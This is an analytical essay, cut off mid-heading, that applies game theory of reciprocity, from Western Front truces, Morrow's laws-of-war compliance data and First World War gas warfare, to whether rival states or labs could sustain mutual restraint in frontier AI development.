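# Does reciprocity under the laws of war carry over to mutual restraint in frontier AI development?

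## How reciprocity works: the tacit truces of the Western Front

Reciprocity means keeping to a limit as long as the other side does, and answering its breaches with breaches of one's own. Enemies at war have often treated each other this way. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit conduct in war. No police force enforces them, and armies keep to them partly because the enemy could respond to a breach by dropping the same limit.

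Proposals to slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, rest on a similar expectation. A small number of companies build these systems, most of them in the United States and China, and few would stop while a rival carried on. The proposals therefore tend to be conditional, with each side holding back as long as the other does. No higher authority could force the two governments to keep such a bargain, so it would last only while each side expected to lose more by cheating than it gained. Soldiers in some wars were in that position, but it is much less clear that AI developers, or the governments behind them, would be.

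A rule of war usually limits conduct, and if an army shells a hospital, the other side knows within hours. An agreement to slow frontier AI would limit development, and a developer could break it inside a data centre months before anyone outside felt an effect. The best-known study of restraint between enemies is about the unwritten truces between opposing trenches in the First World War, where breaches were visible. *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, a chapter of the American political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1984 book, uses game theory to explain those truces. Axelrod and the critics who answered him were writing about soldiers and states. None of them extends the argument to AI developers in these works, so that step is an inference.

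### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Axelrod's tool was the prisoner's dilemma, a game named after a story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor offers the same deal to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did.

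The same structure fits two rivals and a limit. In each round, a side that breaks the limit while the other keeps it gets T, the temptation, and the side that kept it gets S, the sucker's payoff. If both keep it, each gets R, the reward, and if both break it, each gets P, the punishment. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Breaking a limit while the other side still keeps it is called defection, and if the two sides play only once, defection is the better choice for each.

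Rivals who expect to meet again can make their next move depend on the last one. The simplest way is tit-for-tat, which means keeping the limit in the first round and then copying the other side's previous move. Around 1980 Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated game, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the peace researcher Anatol Rapoport, won both. It never outscored its opponent in any match, but it won overall because so many different opponents settled into restraint with it.

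Whether a side gains from restraint depends on how much later rounds count. Game theorists express this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.9 means that a gain in the next round is worth nine tenths of the same gain now. Impatience and any chance that the dealings will end both lower δ.

Now suppose that one side breaks the limit in secret and the other side learns of it only after k rounds. This delay is the detection lag. A side that keeps the limit for ever collects R in every round, which adds up to

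R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A side that cheats collects T for k rounds and then, once the victim has found out and stopped holding back, P in every round after that:

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k · P/(1 − δ).

Keeping the limit pays at least as well when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), and rearranging gives

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

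The derivation assumes that the victim never returns to restraint. No reply is harsher, because a cheater who keeps breaking the limit gets at least P. So if the inequality fails, no milder reply, including tit-for-tat, can make keeping the limit the better choice.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the lag is six rounds, the left-hand side is 0.9^6 = 0.531, and the bargain holds. If it is seven, the left-hand side is 0.478, and the bargain fails. Honesty brings a total payoff of 30. Cheating brings 14 if the victim finds out after one round, 28.7 after six, and 30.9 after seven. Lengthening the lag from six rounds to seven therefore makes cheating the better choice, even though the rivals' intentions have not changed.

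The size of the gain from defecting matters as much as the lag. With R fixed at 3 and P at 1, the table gives the longest lag, in rounds, at which cooperation is still worthwhile.

| Temptation T | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 21 | none | 1 | 2 |

(Axelrod also requires that R exceed the average of T and S, so at the larger values of T, S has to be lower for the game to remain a prisoner's dilemma in his sense. S does not appear in the formula.) At T = 21 and δ = 0.8, cheating yields more than cooperating even if the victim finds out after one round. A breach that wins the whole contest is harder still to deter, because no later rounds remain in which to punish the cheater.

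### Live and let live

By the end of 1914 the war in the west had settled into continuous lines of trenches. The historian Simon Jones, in *Understanding the 1914 Christmas Truce*, compares these conditions to one vast siege and notes that soldiers have always arranged truces when it suited them. Pan Macmillan's synopsis of *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, a history by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, says soldiers spent 90 per cent of their time in combat on small-scale fighting, which left them choices that large battles did not. Ashworth worked from diaries, letters and reminiscences, with material from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Axelrod took his facts from Ashworth and added the game theory.

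In Axelrod's account, the players were battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. A battalion was large enough for the enemy to hold it responsible for attacks from its sector, and small enough for its officers to control what the men did. Each could shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Axelrod argues that shooting to kill while the enemy held back (T) was better than mutual restraint (R) because it left a weaker enemy to face if a major battle came. Mutual shooting to kill (P) was better than being the only side to hold back (S). Both battalions also preferred a quiet sector to exchanging casualties without moving the line, so R was higher than P. The payoffs were different for the Allied generals, who counted on attrition and saw equal losses as a gain because they expected Germany to run out of men first.

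Restraint began in small ways. In November 1914 a British non-commissioned officer noticed that both sides brought up their rations after dark and that nobody fired at that hour. Within a couple of nights the ration parties were laughing and talking on their way back. Heavy rain stopped the fighting in places, and sometimes the fighting did not resume when the weather cleared. Soldiers also arranged truces openly, by shouts and signals, and at Christmas they met between the lines. Alexandre Lafon's *Christmas Truce* places those meetings within the wider system that Ashworth described. Headquarters easily suppressed the open truces, which became rare after some courts-martial. The unspoken ones lasted longer because there was no agreement for an officer to find. In the summer of 1915 a soldier saw that the British could easily shell the ration wagons on the road behind the German trenches,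 and that the Germans would then shell the British wagons in return.

Breaches were common, and the men had habits for dealing with them. A battalion that suffered from rifle grenades might send back two or three for each one it received. The exchange then usually died down, because the side that had started it did not escalate further and much of the fire missed anyway. Apologies helped too. When a German salvo landed during a quiet spell, a Saxon soldier climbed onto his parapet, shouted "We are very sorry about that; we hope no one was hurt", and blamed the Prussian artillery. The British could then infer that the local battalion had not changed its policy, which they could not have known from the shells alone.

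Troop rotation threatened these truces. About every eight days a battalion changed places with another in the rear, and the new arrivals had no history with the men opposite. The outgoing troops explained the local understandings to their replacements, so each side could still expect the other to keep the truce.

### How the raids ended it

Commanders on both sides disliked the quiet sectors, but they could enforce only the orders they could check. A staff officer in the rear could not tell whether a man was shooting to kill or to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

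Raids gave headquarters evidence of fighting that the men could not fake. A raid sent between ten and two hundred men into the enemy trench with orders to kill or capture whoever they found, so it produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. According to Axelrod, the British command adopted raids to show the French that it was doing its share, not to break the truces. But a battalion that had been raided could not know whether more raids would follow, and the raiders could not predict when or where the other side would retaliate. Headquarters also decided the scale of the retaliation, so the men could no longer let an exchange die down as they had before. Men also wanted revenge for dead comrades, and the truces broke down.

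The episode suggests that monitoring can work against restraint, because here the monitors wanted the fighting. The truces had depended on battalions that suffered the retaliation and could act on that knowledge, and they failed once others made the decisions. An understanding between AI laboratories could fail in the same way if a government that wanted speed could see what its own laboratories were doing and give them orders, though this goes beyond the trench evidence.

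### What the critics dispute

Axelrod's facts have held up better than his explanation. His critics include a statistician, a political scientist, two philosophers and a sociologist, and most of them rely on Ashworth, as he did.

The statistician Andrew Gelman questions whether shooting at the enemy served the man who did the shooting, an objection that appeared in an early form in Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005). In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), Gelman concluded that the soldiers were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, repeated or otherwise, and that they held fire because doing so made them immediately safer. On the political science site Good Authority, he added that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get their men to shoot, though he admitted that he had no special knowledge of the war. A reader of his blog post *Joanne Gowa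 scooped me by 22 years* (2010) replied that he had ignored repetition, which is central to Axelrod's case. The reply misses the point, because his objection concerns the payoffs within a single round. If shooting at an enemy who held fire (T) was never better for a soldier than mutual restraint (R), soldiers needed no threat of retaliation to hold fire.

On this point the evidence leans toward Gelman, at least for the quietest sectors. Axelrod ranked firing on a restrained enemy (T) above mutual restraint (R) because of the coming battle, yet one of the soldiers he quotes explained the quiet by saying that neither side meant to advance there. But reciprocity still matters on Gelman's reading, since holding fire was safer largely because the men opposite would fire back within minutes. With so short a delay, the shot and its answer effectively fall in one round, so a prisoner's dilemma with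 immediate retaliation looks to a soldier like self-preservation. On either reading, the threat of retaliation encouraged restraint because retaliation came quickly.

The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) make a broader criticism in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*. They note that, by Ashworth's own estimate, truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and that most of the front was not in a state of truce even before the raids multiplied. Nothing in the game explains why truces arose in some cases and not others. Ashworth's explanation is that they arose overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units had other attitudes and incentives. Lafon similarly lists military norms, close supervision and anger at the enemy as things that held fraternization back. Northcott and Alexandrova also note that two players of tit-for-tat should never breach a truce, whereas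 breaches were common. The sociologist Kazuo Seiyama (2018) likewise objects, in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, that occasional attacks followed by contained retaliation do not match the equilibrium that Axelrod's readers take from him.

That last objection is more serious for tit-for-tat as a description than for reciprocity in general. Real rivals misread each other, and under strict tit-for-tat one mistaken retaliation can set off a long series of others. When Axelrod and a colleague later reran the tournament with occasional misunderstandings, a version that left about one breach in ten unpunished did well. Soldiers in the trenches dealt with the same problem differently, by replying sharply and then returning to calm.

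Northcott and Alexandrova object that the soldiers understood the logic of reciprocity perfectly well and needed no game theorist to explain it. One soldier wrote a short story in which British troops, ordered to carry out a raid, bargain with the Germans for a dead body to send to headquarters instead. Their criticism does undermine any attempt to infer from the trenches how often reciprocity will succeed. It was possible there under favourable circumstances, but on most of the front it did not happen. Bargains between battalions also show little about bargains between states. According to Northcott and Alexandrova, Joanne Gowa had already doubted in her review of the book, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), that so simple a game could be much use in studying international relations. Statistics on whole wars, like those the political scientist James Morrow compiled, are better evidence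 about how states behave.

### Five conditions

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asked which conditions favour cooperation between states that have no government above them. Jervis (1978) had already given part of an answer in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, arguing that cooperation is likelier when a side gains little by exploiting the other and loses little if exploited itself. The formula and the trenches together suggest five conditions, and each can fail while the other four hold.

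Quick observation keeps k small. A battalion under fire knew of a breach as soon as the shell landed, without inspectors or an intelligence service.

Repeated dealings keep δ high only if the two sides expect to go on facing each other, with no known last round in which a breach would go unpunished. Nobody in a quiet sector in 1915 knew when the war would end.

Because the gain from cheating was limited, the payoff for cheating (T) was not much higher than the payoff for mutual restraint (R). A rifle grenade that fell into a trench could kill eight or nine men without changing the balance between the battalions. No single day's cheating could give either side a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that that side no longer had to fear retaliation.

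The formula assumes that both sides can recognise a breach, so it has no term for how clear the line is. The soldiers had to establish what counted as a breach. In one sector, a flag marked the places that snipers on both sides left alone, and the hour from eight to nine in the morning was reserved for private business. Elsewhere, the British fired an evening gun at seven, always at the same target, so punctually that Germans crawled out to watch the shell burst. The gun looked like aggression to headquarters, but the Germans could tell that it was routine and would have recognised a shot at any other hour as something new.

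The ability to retaliate makes P a real prospect. German snipers would fire at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and gunners would drop a few accurate shells where they did no harm, so that nobody mistook restraint for weakness. The artillery was the weak point in these truces because its guns stood far behind the line, where enemy infantry could hardly touch them, and gunners therefore had less reason to keep the peace. The infantry tried to win the gunners over with gifts of food and asked new forward observers not to start trouble. According to Ashworth, cited by Northcott and Alexandrova, when enemy guns opened up, the infantry also asked its own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who could then be relied on to press their own artillery to stop.

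## Compliance in the interstate wars of the twentieth century

Soldiers who broke a truce in the trenches usually suffered the retaliation themselves. A government that breaks a rule of war is further from the consequences and has more to gain, so restraint between battalions does not imply restraint between states. James Morrow tested reciprocity between governments across nearly a century of wars. He published his main findings in the 2007 article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* and a longer account in his 2014 book *Order Within Anarchy*. Detailed counts appear in draft chapters he presented at the *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, a seminar series of the Institute for International Law and Justice at New York University, though the published book may have revised them.

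### What a treaty adds to the threat

In Morrow's account, a rule of war lasts if each side does best by keeping it, given what the other side does, and expects the other to keep doing so. Game theorists call such a pattern an equilibrium and the shared expectation behind it a common conjecture. A single war can have several equilibria, some restrained and some brutal, so the same two armies, with the same weapons and interests, could settle on quite different rules.

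A treaty helps governments settle on one set of rules. They negotiate the text in public, and a government that ratifies it signals to future enemies which limits it is prepared to accept. A government that plans to ignore those limits has a reason not to ratify. Japan never ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, and it mistreated its prisoners in the Second World War. But ratification does not force anyone to comply. Morrow (2014) argues in *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* that the treaty creates the expectation of restraint, and that the threat of reciprocity enforces it when self-control fails.

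Governments that accept a rule may still read it to suit themselves, which Morrow calls self-interested interpretation. In 1602 the Duke of Savoy's troops tried to scale the walls of Geneva at night. The Genevans captured 13 of them and tried and executed them within a day, arguing that they were criminals rather than prisoners of war because the duke had not declared war. Germany argued similarly in 1915 that a ban on gas projectiles did not cover gas released from cylinders. Such readings make the other side doubt the commitment as a whole, and they can set off a spiral of retaliation. More detailed treaties leave less room for such interpretations but cannot cover every case.

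Soldiers may also break a rule that their government keeps. In Morrow's model of the battlefield, soldiers from the two armies meet at random and each decides whether to commit a violation. If being the only victim is much worse than a mutual violation, soldiers who would rather hold back commit violations to protect themselves once they expect enough of the enemy to do so. Two armies can therefore end up in restraint or in general brutality, depending on what their soldiers expect. Military discipline helps only where offenders are easy to find. In the model, a government that can find them easily deters every violation, and one that cannot does not try.

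### When a breach pays a government

In *Modeling Minutia*, the mathematical companion to these chapters, Morrow (2009) treats a war as a series of battles along a line of positions that runs from one side's total defeat to its total victory. Each battle moves the war one position toward the winner's total victory, and both sides suffer losses. Before any battle, either side can surrender the stakes, which are worth 1 to each side.

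A government can also order its soldiers to break a rule. The breach raises its chance of winning the next battle by r, costs it d, and makes the battle more costly for the enemy. Let V(k) be the value to that government of fighting on from position k. If it wins the next battle it has V(k + 1), and if it loses it has V(k − 1). The breach turns a defeat into a victory with probability r, so, leaving retaliation aside, it pays when

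r[V(k + 1) − V(k − 1)] > d.

The term in brackets is the value of a single battle, and it grows as a side approaches victory. Suppose the positions run from 0 to 6, each side has an even chance of winning each battle, and each battle lowers each side's payoff by 0.02. If both sides otherwise keep the rules, a breach with r = 0.1 has the following effect.

| Position | Value of fighting on | Value at stake in the next battle | Expected gain from a breach |
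|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.049 |

If the government loses 0.04 by committing the breach, it benefits overall only at positions 4 and 5. A side far from victory gains little from winning one battle because it still has many to win, while at position 5 the next victory ends the war.

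Reciprocity matters when the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain by breaching the rule alone but both would be worse off if both breached it than if both complied. If neither side gains from a breach, the rule needs no enforcement. If only one side gains, reciprocity cannot protect the rule, because the other side either cannot retaliate effectively or would be worse off if it did.

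In that case the rule is hardest to keep when one side is a single victory from winning the war. Say that this side wins the next battle with probability q if it keeps the rule. If it loses, it falls back one position. Fighting on from there is worth H if both sides are still keeping the rule, and B if the enemy answers the breach and both break the rule in the following battle. The side does at least as well by keeping the rule when

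(1 − q)(H − B) ≥ r(1 − B) − d.

The left-hand side is the harm done by retaliation, multiplied by the chance that the war lasts long enough for retaliation to happen. The right-hand side is the breaching side's gain from the breach minus its loss. In the example, H is 0.51. If the enemy's breach also reduces this side's payoff by 0.04, then B is 0.43. The left-hand side is then 0.04 and the right-hand side is 0.017, so the threat of retaliation works. If r is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the right-hand side rises to 0.075 and the threat fails. The stronger side has a higher q and is less likely to face retaliation, so Morrow expects it to be more likely than the weaker side to break the agreement.

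He predicted that most first violations would come early in a war, because a government that gains from a breach at the outset has no reason to wait. He also predicted that those that came late would come from the winning side, which contradicts the common view that states break the rules in desperation, when they are about to lose.

### What the warring states did

Morrow and Hyeran Jo began with the interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991 listed by the Correlates of War project, a dataset widely used by political scientists. They split each war into pairs of states that fought each other and recorded how each state treated each enemy in nine areas: aerial bombing, armistices and ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, the wounded, and declarations of war. The main analysis leaves out declarations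 of war, because a state declares war only once and the enemy has nothing to reciprocate.

Each case was graded on how serious the violations were and how often they happened, and Morrow combined the two grades into four levels of compliance. Full compliance means no reported violations, and high compliance means minor violations or infrequent major ones. Low compliance means frequent major violations by a state that did not ignore the rule altogether. Non-compliance means major violations on a massive scale. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent non-compliance.

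States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians, followed by those on prisoners of war. Morrow attributes this to how much scope each area gives individuals to commit violations. Any armed soldier can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender, but nobody can fire a gas shell unless headquarters supplies it. When individuals commit many of the violations, the enemy cannot easily distinguish policy from indiscipline, and may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply. The worst conduct was nonetheless usually policy. Where governments had ordered or probably ordered the violations, nearly three fifths of cases were in the bottom two levels of compliance, compared with a third where individuals had acted alone.

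The two sides of a pair tended to behave alike. The draft's table has 1,066 observations, counting each of 533 pairs once from each side. In 580 observations both sides were at the same level of compliance, and in only 76 were they more than one level apart. If the two sides' conduct had been unrelated, the same totals would have given about 348 matches and 234 gaps of more than one level.

Chemical and biological weapons account for 79 of the 135 pairs in which both sides complied fully. Morrow treated a state as compliant if the specialist histories recorded no use of these weapons, and he assumed that any state could have acquired them. A state with no gas and no plan to get any therefore counts as compliant. Without those 79 pairs, the share of exact matches falls from 54 to 46 per cent, which is still above the roughly 33 per cent expected by chance.

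States also seem to have responded to a breach in the same area of the laws of war. Morrow checked whether unusually bad conduct by one side in one area went with unusually bad conduct by its enemy in another. Only 5 of the 28 correlations were significant at the 10 per cent level, when about 3 would be expected by chance, and 2 of the 5 were in the opposite direction. He calls the barriers between areas firewalls, though he admits the evidence for them is weak.

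### Ratification, clear rules and timing

In the raw figures, full compliance was only slightly more common where both sides had ratified the latest treaty (42 per cent) than where they had not (39 per cent). Morrow then used a statistical model to control for the area of law, the type of government, the balance of power and the intensity of the war. It showed that states responded to violations more strongly when both sides had ratified, by between about a quarter and 160 per cent depending on the comparison. Morrow reported the same effect in the 2007 article, and also found that ratification made democracies more likely to comply but had no effect on other states. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, partly because democracies carried out aerial bombing on a large scale and no treaty in force specifically covered it.

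The effect of joint ratification on reciprocity is less certain than it sounds. In a simpler comparison in the IILJ draft, the average distance between two enemies' compliance levels is 0.50 where both had ratified, 0.50 where neither had, and 0.66 where only one had. Unless one accepts the statistical model's adjustments, joint ratification therefore seems to have gone with closer matching only when compared with one-sided ratification. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the 2014 book, the legal scholar Adam Chilton complained that even readers with statistical training would struggle to follow how Morrow tested each hypothesis.

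Morrow's draft is inconsistent on whether clear rules help. He reports that the strength of a reply was about the same whether the breach was plainly illegal or open to dispute, and that clarity made a difference only where the two sides had not both ratified. Yet he concludes that states respond more strongly to clear violations. Only ten violations in the data were in clear legal dispute between states that had both ratified, so the evidence that a recognisable line matters, which was plain in the trenches, is thin at the level of states.

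The evidence on timing is better. The risk of a first violation was highest at the start of a war and fell by more than half within a month. Morrow estimates that once one side had broken a rule, the chance that the other followed was more than 40 per cent by the next day and about five in six within five days.

A falling risk of a breach fits the prediction that states which gain from breaking a rule do so early. But the risk would also fall if some governments had never meant to keep the rule and broke it immediately, leaving only the more restrained ones to be observed later.

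Morrow found nine cases in which the first violation came after at least a year of war and the violator had a poor record of compliance. He concluded that they supported neither his prediction about the winning side nor the view that desperate losers break the rules. The violator was not clearly winning in any of them. Turkey and Germany were ahead when they began to mistreat British and Italian prisoners, but each had just captured that enemy's soldiers in large numbers for the first time. In five cases neither side was ahead. Iraq was losing ground when it turned to gas against Iran, and Serbia was already beaten in 1915 when it marched about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains. Chilton writes that Morrow found support for his hypotheses in the book. This prediction was one of them, but the cases in the draft do not support it.

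Another set of cases fits the model more closely. Morrow identified 17 cases in which a state committed the first serious violations early in a war, although his statistical estimates gave it a low risk of doing so. He judged that in at least 11 of them the breach favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated in kind. France seized German merchant ships in 1914 while the British navy kept the German fleet in port, and Germany lost almost two thirds of its merchant shipping to seizure and internment within a month. In 1941 Germany destroyed much of the Soviet air force in the first days of its invasion and could then bomb Soviet cities with little fear of retaliation in kind. These are Morrow's own judgements, made after the event, but the pattern is hard to explain if governments ignored the prospect of retaliation.

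### Matching conduct without proof of reciprocity

Morrow's data give each state a single grade for a whole war, so they cannot show who broke a rule first, how the other side responded, or what happened next. He would have preferred a full list of violations, but none exists for most wars because perpetrators hide their crimes and enemies invent accusations. The dates of first violations help a little, but he warns that a violation that follows another within days may not be a response to it. Two armies that begin fighting on the same day may both begin mistreating prisoners that week for their own reasons.

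Two armies may behave alike for reasons other than reciprocity. A long and bloody war worsens the conduct of both, and Morrow found that compliance fell as battle deaths rose. Both sides may also have poor discipline, or hold similar views about whose lives matter. Each side's conduct also influences the other's, and Morrow tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, a statistical stand-in for the enemy's behaviour that should not depend on the first side's acts. The reliability of the correction depends on how well the stand-in meets that condition and tracks the enemy's behaviour.

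Reciprocity may not explain even the example that Chilton thinks best illustrates Morrow's theory, Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 100,000 prisoners from the western powers died in German camps, 4 per cent of those held, compared with more than 3 million Soviet prisoners, or 57 per cent. Germany and the western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not, so the contrast is what Morrow's theory predicts. But the IILJ draft dates the first serious German violation against Soviet prisoners to 22 June 1941, the day of the invasion, so Germany cannot have been responding to anything the Soviet army had done in that war. Nazi racial policy is an obvious alternative explanation. Morrow considers cultural explanations for the treatment of prisoners and rejects them in favour of reciprocity, but in this case at least, Germany seems to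 have decided in advance how it would treat Soviet prisoners.

Warring sides also often had trouble observing each other's conduct. Early in 1942, under pressure from the United States and its allies, Japan said that it would apply the 1929 convention with the necessary changes. The Allies could not verify the promise because the camps lay behind Japanese lines, and Japan did not come close to keeping it. On the battlefield, where Allied soldiers could see what the Japanese did, some Japanese soldiers raised white flags to lure Americans into the open. American soldiers and marines responded by ignoring white flags and ceasing to take prisoners. Reciprocity operated on conduct that each side could observe, but the treatment that killed prisoners in the camps went largely unseen.

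Morrow studied only wars between states, which have become rarer than wars within them. Chilton notes that almost every state has now ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so ratification no longer separates states that intend to comply from those that do not. For the same reason, he thinks it is a mistake to press reluctant governments to ratify new treaties.

### A law that rejects conditions

The bargain Morrow describes depends on the threat of retaliation in kind, but the Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against the people they protect. The first article of each convention also commits states to respect it "in all circumstances". A government that starves its prisoners because the enemy starves prisoners is therefore itself in breach.

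The political scientist Bryan Peeler discusses this conflict in two posts for the Lieber Institute, a military law centre at West Point. *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) explains that the founders of the Red Cross distrusted reciprocity from the start because they did not want care for the wounded to depend on the enemy's behaviour. Peeler argues that governments have nonetheless continued to reason reciprocally. The United States and the United Kingdom, for example, objected to a 1977 treaty that extended prisoner-of-war status to irregular fighters, partly because such fighters might not reciprocate. Peeler thinks reciprocity persists because rules work better when each side expects the other to follow them, fairness is built into the law, and governments justify their restraint by what they expect in return.

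The second post, the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), distinguishes specific reciprocity, an immediate exchange of restraint for restraint, from diffuse reciprocity. In the diffuse kind, a state complies whatever the enemy does because it expects allies, the public and international bodies to reward it over time. Peeler thinks the conventions moved the law from specific toward diffuse reciprocity. Specific reciprocity survives in practice, since Russia and Ukraine still exchange prisoners.

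Peeler's evidence consists mostly of government statements and a few well-known practices. It supports his claim that governments think in these terms, but it does not establish that they comply more because they do. Diffuse reciprocity also differs from the bargain discussed so far, since a state that wants a good reputation can keep complying while its enemy cheats. Whether reputation would be enough to keep a state complying depends on how much harm the cheating does. A state can usually survive the mistreatment of some of its soldiers, but the approval of third parties would be little comfort to a government that expected a rival's secret breach to leave it permanently behind.

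### A side close to winning

The near-victory result describes the situation people fear in AI, in which a government or company believes that one more generation of systems would give it a decisive advantage. Morrow does not discuss AI, so applying his model to it is an inference.

The inequality for a side one victory from the end shows why that belief would be dangerous. Suppose that the breach makes victory certain, so that r equals 1 − q. The condition for keeping the rule then reduces to

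d ≥ (1 − q)(1 − H).

The term B, which stood for the violator's position after the enemy had retaliated, has disappeared because a side that is sure to win never reaches that position. The severity of the threatened retaliation therefore no longer affects the decision. In the numerical example, the government would be deterred only if its loss from the breach were at least 0.25, about six times the 0.04 assumed earlier.

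The nine late violations in Morrow's data are weak evidence against this worry, even though no clear winner committed any of them. A state that is clearly winning a war can usually finish it lawfully, and many of the rules in his data, such as those on prisoners, have little effect on who wins. Under an agreement to limit frontier AI, the forbidden act would be the one expected to bring victory. The early violations in which the victim could not reply effectively are the closer parallel, and they support the worry.

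More encouragingly, states in these wars complied best where only the leadership could order a breach. A very large training run is more like a gas attack than a soldier's crime in that respect, because it needs senior approval. A rival that discovered such a run would have less reason to wonder whether it was policy. The rival would still have to discover it early, while r was small enough for a response to matter.

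## Poison gas from Ypres to the Iran–Iraq war

Gas comes closer to a contest over technology than any other weapon that armies have tried to limit. Chemists invented the agents, only governments could supply them to the front, and each new agent started a search for protection against it. Germany broke a ban on gas in 1915, and its enemies soon abandoned the ban too. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies kept large stocks but never used them on each other's forces. But Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

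### Cylinders and projectiles

In 1899, before anyone had made a gas shell, a conference at The Hague adopted a declaration against "projectiles the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (quoted in NDU Press 2020). The political scientists Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban mattered little. The ban was also openly reciprocal. It bound the signatories only in wars with one another, and it lapsed as soon as a non-signatory joined either side.

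On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. The Hague declaration covered only projectiles, so Germany could maintain that releasing gas from cylinders did not violate it. According to *The First Chemical Weapon Used in World War I*, a post on a practitioner's blog, Germany argued this during the war and for two decades afterwards. It also argued that the French had already voided the declaration by using tear-gas grenades, which were projectiles.

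The official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* of 25 June 1915 relied only on the charge against the French. It reproduced a French War Ministry instruction from February, which described the vapours from tear-gas grenades and cartridges as not deadly, "at least when small quantities are used". German officials read this as an admission that larger quantities killed. French troops had fired tear-gas rifle grenades since August 1914, though 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* calls them extremely ineffective. But Germany had also fired gas shells before Ypres, including 18,000 at Bolimov on the Eastern Front in January 1915. The cylinder argument could not excuse those shells, and it did not address a separate Hague rule against poison and poisoned weapons, which applied however the poison was delivered.

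On 18 May 1915 Harold Tennant, a junior British war minister, told the House of Commons that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but that its object was obviously to stop the diffusion of gas by any means (Hansard, 1915). Germany gained nothing from its literal reading, because the Allies responded to what German troops had done, and the effects were plain to everyone in the trenches. That reading was a self-interested interpretation in Morrow's sense, and it would probably have worked better if the breach had been hard to see.

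The Allies also had specific intelligence 16 days before the attack and did not act on it, partly because they trusted the treaty. Hansard's *Asphyxiating Gases Use by Germans* records that on 4 May Ronald McNeill, a member of Parliament, asked about an official dispatch of 6 April. The dispatch reported that German prisoners had disclosed a plan to use poisonous gas stored under pressure in steel cylinders. Tennant replied that he knew of no such warning and that, despite rumours, nobody had believed a signatory could commit so serious a breach. British commanders had in fact known of the preparations for several days and assumed that the attack would fail.

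### What the first use won

The attack caused panic. The Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners, 51 guns and ground that they held for two and a half years. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, had meant it mainly as a diversion to hide troop movements to the east, and he had no reserves ready to exploit the gap. Two days later the Germans released gas again, this time against Canadian troops with improvised protection, and pushed the line back only slightly. Four more gas attacks in May failed to drive the Allies from the Ypres salient. In June the British army issued 2.5 million chemically treated hoods.

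The Allies took longer to retaliate than to protect their troops. On 18 May, 26 days after the attack, Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, told the House of Lords that the British and French governments believed their troops needed "similar methods". The Marquess of Lansdowne, for the opposition, agreed that Britain could not let gas destroy its army without reprisals (Hansard, 1915). The cabinet took several meetings to approve them. British troops first released chlorine on 25 September at the battle of Loos, 156 days after Ypres. There was almost no wind, and some of the gas drifted back, causing 2,639 British casualties in three days, seven of them fatal. France first fired shells filled with phosgene, a more lethal gas, in February 1916, and Germany replied with a similar shell within weeks.

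Germany therefore had about five months in the west before the Allies retaliated with gas, but it gained little in that time. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, one of its army commanders, had worried beforehand that the prevailing westerly winds would favour the Allies once they copied the weapon, and he was right. Of some 220 cloud attacks in the war, the British made 150 and the Germans 50. In the east, Russia had weaker industry and took more than a year to retaliate. German cylinder attacks there caused heavy casualties throughout the 18 months they lasted.

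Retaliation did not restore the ban. In the trenches, a sharp reply to a rifle grenade was usually a signal, and the exchange then died down. Kitchener, by contrast, wanted to remove a disadvantage and gave no sign that Britain would stop if Germany did. Both sides then built research institutes, factories and special gas units. By the armistice, gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition, 35 per cent of French and 25 per cent of British. A breach can permanently end a limit if the victim responds by developing the forbidden weapon, even when the breach is visible and the gain from it is limited.

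### Why Germany and the Allies held back after 1939

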